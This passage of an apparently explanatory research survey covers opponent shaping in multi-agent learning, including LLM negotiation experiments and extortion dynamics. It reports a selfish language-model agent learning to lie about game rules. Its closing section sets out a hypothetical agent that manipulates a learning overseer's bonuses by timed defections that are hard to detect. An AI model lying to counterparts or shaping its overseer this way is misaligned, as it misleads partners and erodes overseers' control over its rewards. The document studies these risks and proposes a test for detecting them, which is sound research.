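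$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Bigr)A^2_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If the game has gone better than expected for agent 1, the sum in brackets is positive, and agent 1 learns to favour actions that help agent 2. If the game has gone badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt agent 2. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this led to behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

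Duque and colleagues proved that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push agents out of an equilibrium they have reached, though it can still affect which one they reach. Paying agent 1 for its partner's cooperation changes agent 1's past advantages, so even a payment that preserves the equilibria could influence an agent trained with the term.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Qwen 2.5, a language model with seven billion parameters. In one of their games, two agents divide coins worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. Each agent knows only its own half of the information that determines who values the coins more. They each send one message and then propose a split. The pair does best by being honest and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

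Agents trained only on their own reward told the truth and then demanded everything. The table compares the average rewards per round.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards, both | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards, and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, both | 41.6 | 41.6 |
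| Advantage Alignment, and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

An overseer might try a simple intervention, training each agent on the sum of all agents' rewards. This produced the best results when both agents trained this way, but a selfish agent could exploit an agent that did. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less joint reward but were much harder to exploit.

Piche and colleagues also trained selfish agents against opponents that no longer learned. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the selfish agent learned to win more coins, sometimes by lying about the rules. It learned to cooperate when its opponent was a model trained with Advantage Alignment. A fixed strategy can thus shape a learner if it makes cooperation the learner's best response.

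The training was less dependable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, and three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. The method also needs the other agents' advantage values during training, which competing companies would have little reason to share.

### When shapers cooperate and when they extort

Shaping helps both sides when the shaper's best outcome is also good for its partner. In the Stag Hunt, the shaper gets the highest reward if both hunt stag, so it has no reason to exploit a naive learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets the highest reward by defecting against a cooperator, and the result of shaping depends on who else is learning. *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) works out this dependence for the repeated game, using exact gradients.

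| Who learns | Result |
|---|---|
| One shaper and naive learners | The shaper extorts the naive learners |
| Two shapers that first learned to extort naive learners | Cooperation |
| A mixed group of shapers and naive learners | The shapers cooperate with one another |
| Shapers only, from the start | Mutual defection |

Extortion can turn into cooperation because an extortion strategy rewards its partner for cooperating more. When two extorters meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and neither gives in to extortion as easily as a naive learner would. Shapers that never meet a naive learner can't discover any of this, because shapers change their strategies only after a long series of episodes. During the series nobody appears to be learning, so a shaper can't find out that its behaviour affects what others learn.

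This also explains why LOLA agents can do worse against each other when they look further ahead. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current strategy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, this imagined learner still resembles the real partner, which is a shaper too, and the pair learns to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues let the agents look 20 steps ahead, the imagined learner drifted away from the real one. Both agents then tried to extort each other, and both earned little. They had, however, become better at exploiting naive learners, and the same strategy succeeded in extorting a new one.

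In practice, a shaper has to learn from samples of play, where the effect of a single action is hard to detect. If a naive learner averages over a batch of $B$ games, one action in one game changes its update by only about $1/B$, but the changed strategy then affects all $B$ games. Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule that credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. Agents trained with this rule in a mixed group learned to extort naive learners and cooperate with one another, without being told which kind they were facing. With the M-FOS rule and the same type of network, the whole group ended up defecting.

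The results were similar in a two-player version of Cleanup, the game with the polluted river and the orchard. Shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, but the naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods, because a cleaner river produces more apples. Shapers playing each other shared the cleaning more evenly and were less likely to zap each other (a zap puts a player out of action for a while).

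### More than two agents

Each agent has less influence over a larger group. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested groups of three to five agents in four social dilemmas. A single shaper usually raised total welfare compared with a group of naive learners, but its advantage shrank as the group grew. It had particular trouble in games that reward cooperation only if a majority takes part, such as the paper's version of the Stag Hunt.

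The number of agents that must cooperate matters as well as the size of the group. In a game about a shared resource, at least three agents had to cooperate, whether the group had four members or five. If everyone chooses at random, this happens 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five, so the larger group is more likely to reach the good outcome by chance.

Adding shapers had mixed effects on welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. Above that share, it fell because too many shapers were exploiting too few naive learners. In a game where one agent has to clear the snow for everyone, more shapers raised welfare because they made sure a naive learner did the shovelling. The shapers in a group evolved together and never met shapers from other groups, so the results may not apply to shapers that different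 people have trained separately.

Advantage Alignment has done better in larger groups. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues tested five copies of their best agent alongside two agents that overharvest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish agent scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63 and the best competing method averaged 0.94.

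*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) compares opponent shaping with added rewards in a simulated economy of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them, and investors decide which companies to fund. In the comparison runs, investors received a shaping reward for funding companies with good environmental scores. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, received no such reward but ended with more total wealth than the others. They also spent the least on reducing climate risk, yet brought it down to the lowest level the simulation allows. They did this by spending at the critical moments and sharing the cost, while selfish learners spent too much without coordinating.

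The researchers also trained agents on the sum of everyone's rewards. This stopped working with more than two companies and two investors, probably because each agent could no longer tell which of its actions had helped. Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten agents. One reason may be a bias early in training. While an agent's strategy is improving, its expectations lag behind, so it does better than it expected. This makes the sum of its past advantages positive, so it learns to help the others. The bias fades once its expectations catch up.

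There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. With the simulation's original settings, even very strong environmental incentives made little difference, so the researchers multiplied by 70 the parameter that sets how strongly spending reduces climate risk. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment also shared parameters, one set for all companies and one for all investors, while the comparison agents did not. The researchers chose the better version of each method, but sharing parameters may account for some of the coordination.

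### An overseer that can be shaped

An overseer that adjusts its rewards during play is another learner in the game, so an agent can shape its learning too. For example (this one isn't from a published source), suppose an overseer gives each of two agents a separate bonus, from 0 to 3, for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The overseer raises an agent's bonus a little when that agent has recently cooperated less than 90% of the time, and lowers it when the agent has cooperated more.

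With naive learners, each bonus fluctuates around 1, where cooperating and defecting earn the same. Each agent cooperates about 90% of the time and earns about 3.7 per round. A shaper can instead cooperate 89% of the time, which raises its bonus to 3 and keeps it there. It then earns about 5.5 per round, and its defections reduce its earnings by only 0.22 per round. The overseer comes within a percentage point of its target, but gives this agent about 2.7 per round in bonuses instead of 0.9.

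A bonus of 3 should be enough to make a self-interested agent with these payoffs cooperate almost always, so an overseer that knows the payoffs could notice that something is wrong. An overseer that doesn't know them can't easily distinguish a shaper from an agent that finds cooperation unusually costly. Delaying the response would make the shaper wait longer for its higher bonus, but this helps only if the shaper is impatient.

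The closest evidence that this could work is M-FOS's success against LOLA. LOLA looks one step ahead, like the overseer of Baumann and colleagues, but is itself a player in the game. None of the shaping experiments described here included an overseer that learned, and the investment study assumed no central planner. The simulated taxpayers of Zheng and colleagues could have influenced an overseer's later decisions, but the researchers' measure of gaming couldn't detect such influence.

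A direct test would need an overseer that keeps adjusting its rewards and an agent that trains over many complete runs of the overseer's learning. Higher reward alone wouldn't prove that the agent had shaped the overseer, because it might have found a loophole in the rules, as the taxpayers did when they shifted income between years. To check, researchers could record the bonuses from such a run, in order, and train a second agent on the recording, where nothing it does can change the next bonus. In the example above, the second agent would learn to cooperate every time once the recorded bonus stayed above 1. If the first agent kept defecting 11% of the time, it would be giving up reward to influence the overseer. The researchers should also test the first agent on overseers that adjust at other speeds, to see whether it has learned to shape overseers in general or only the one it trained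 with.
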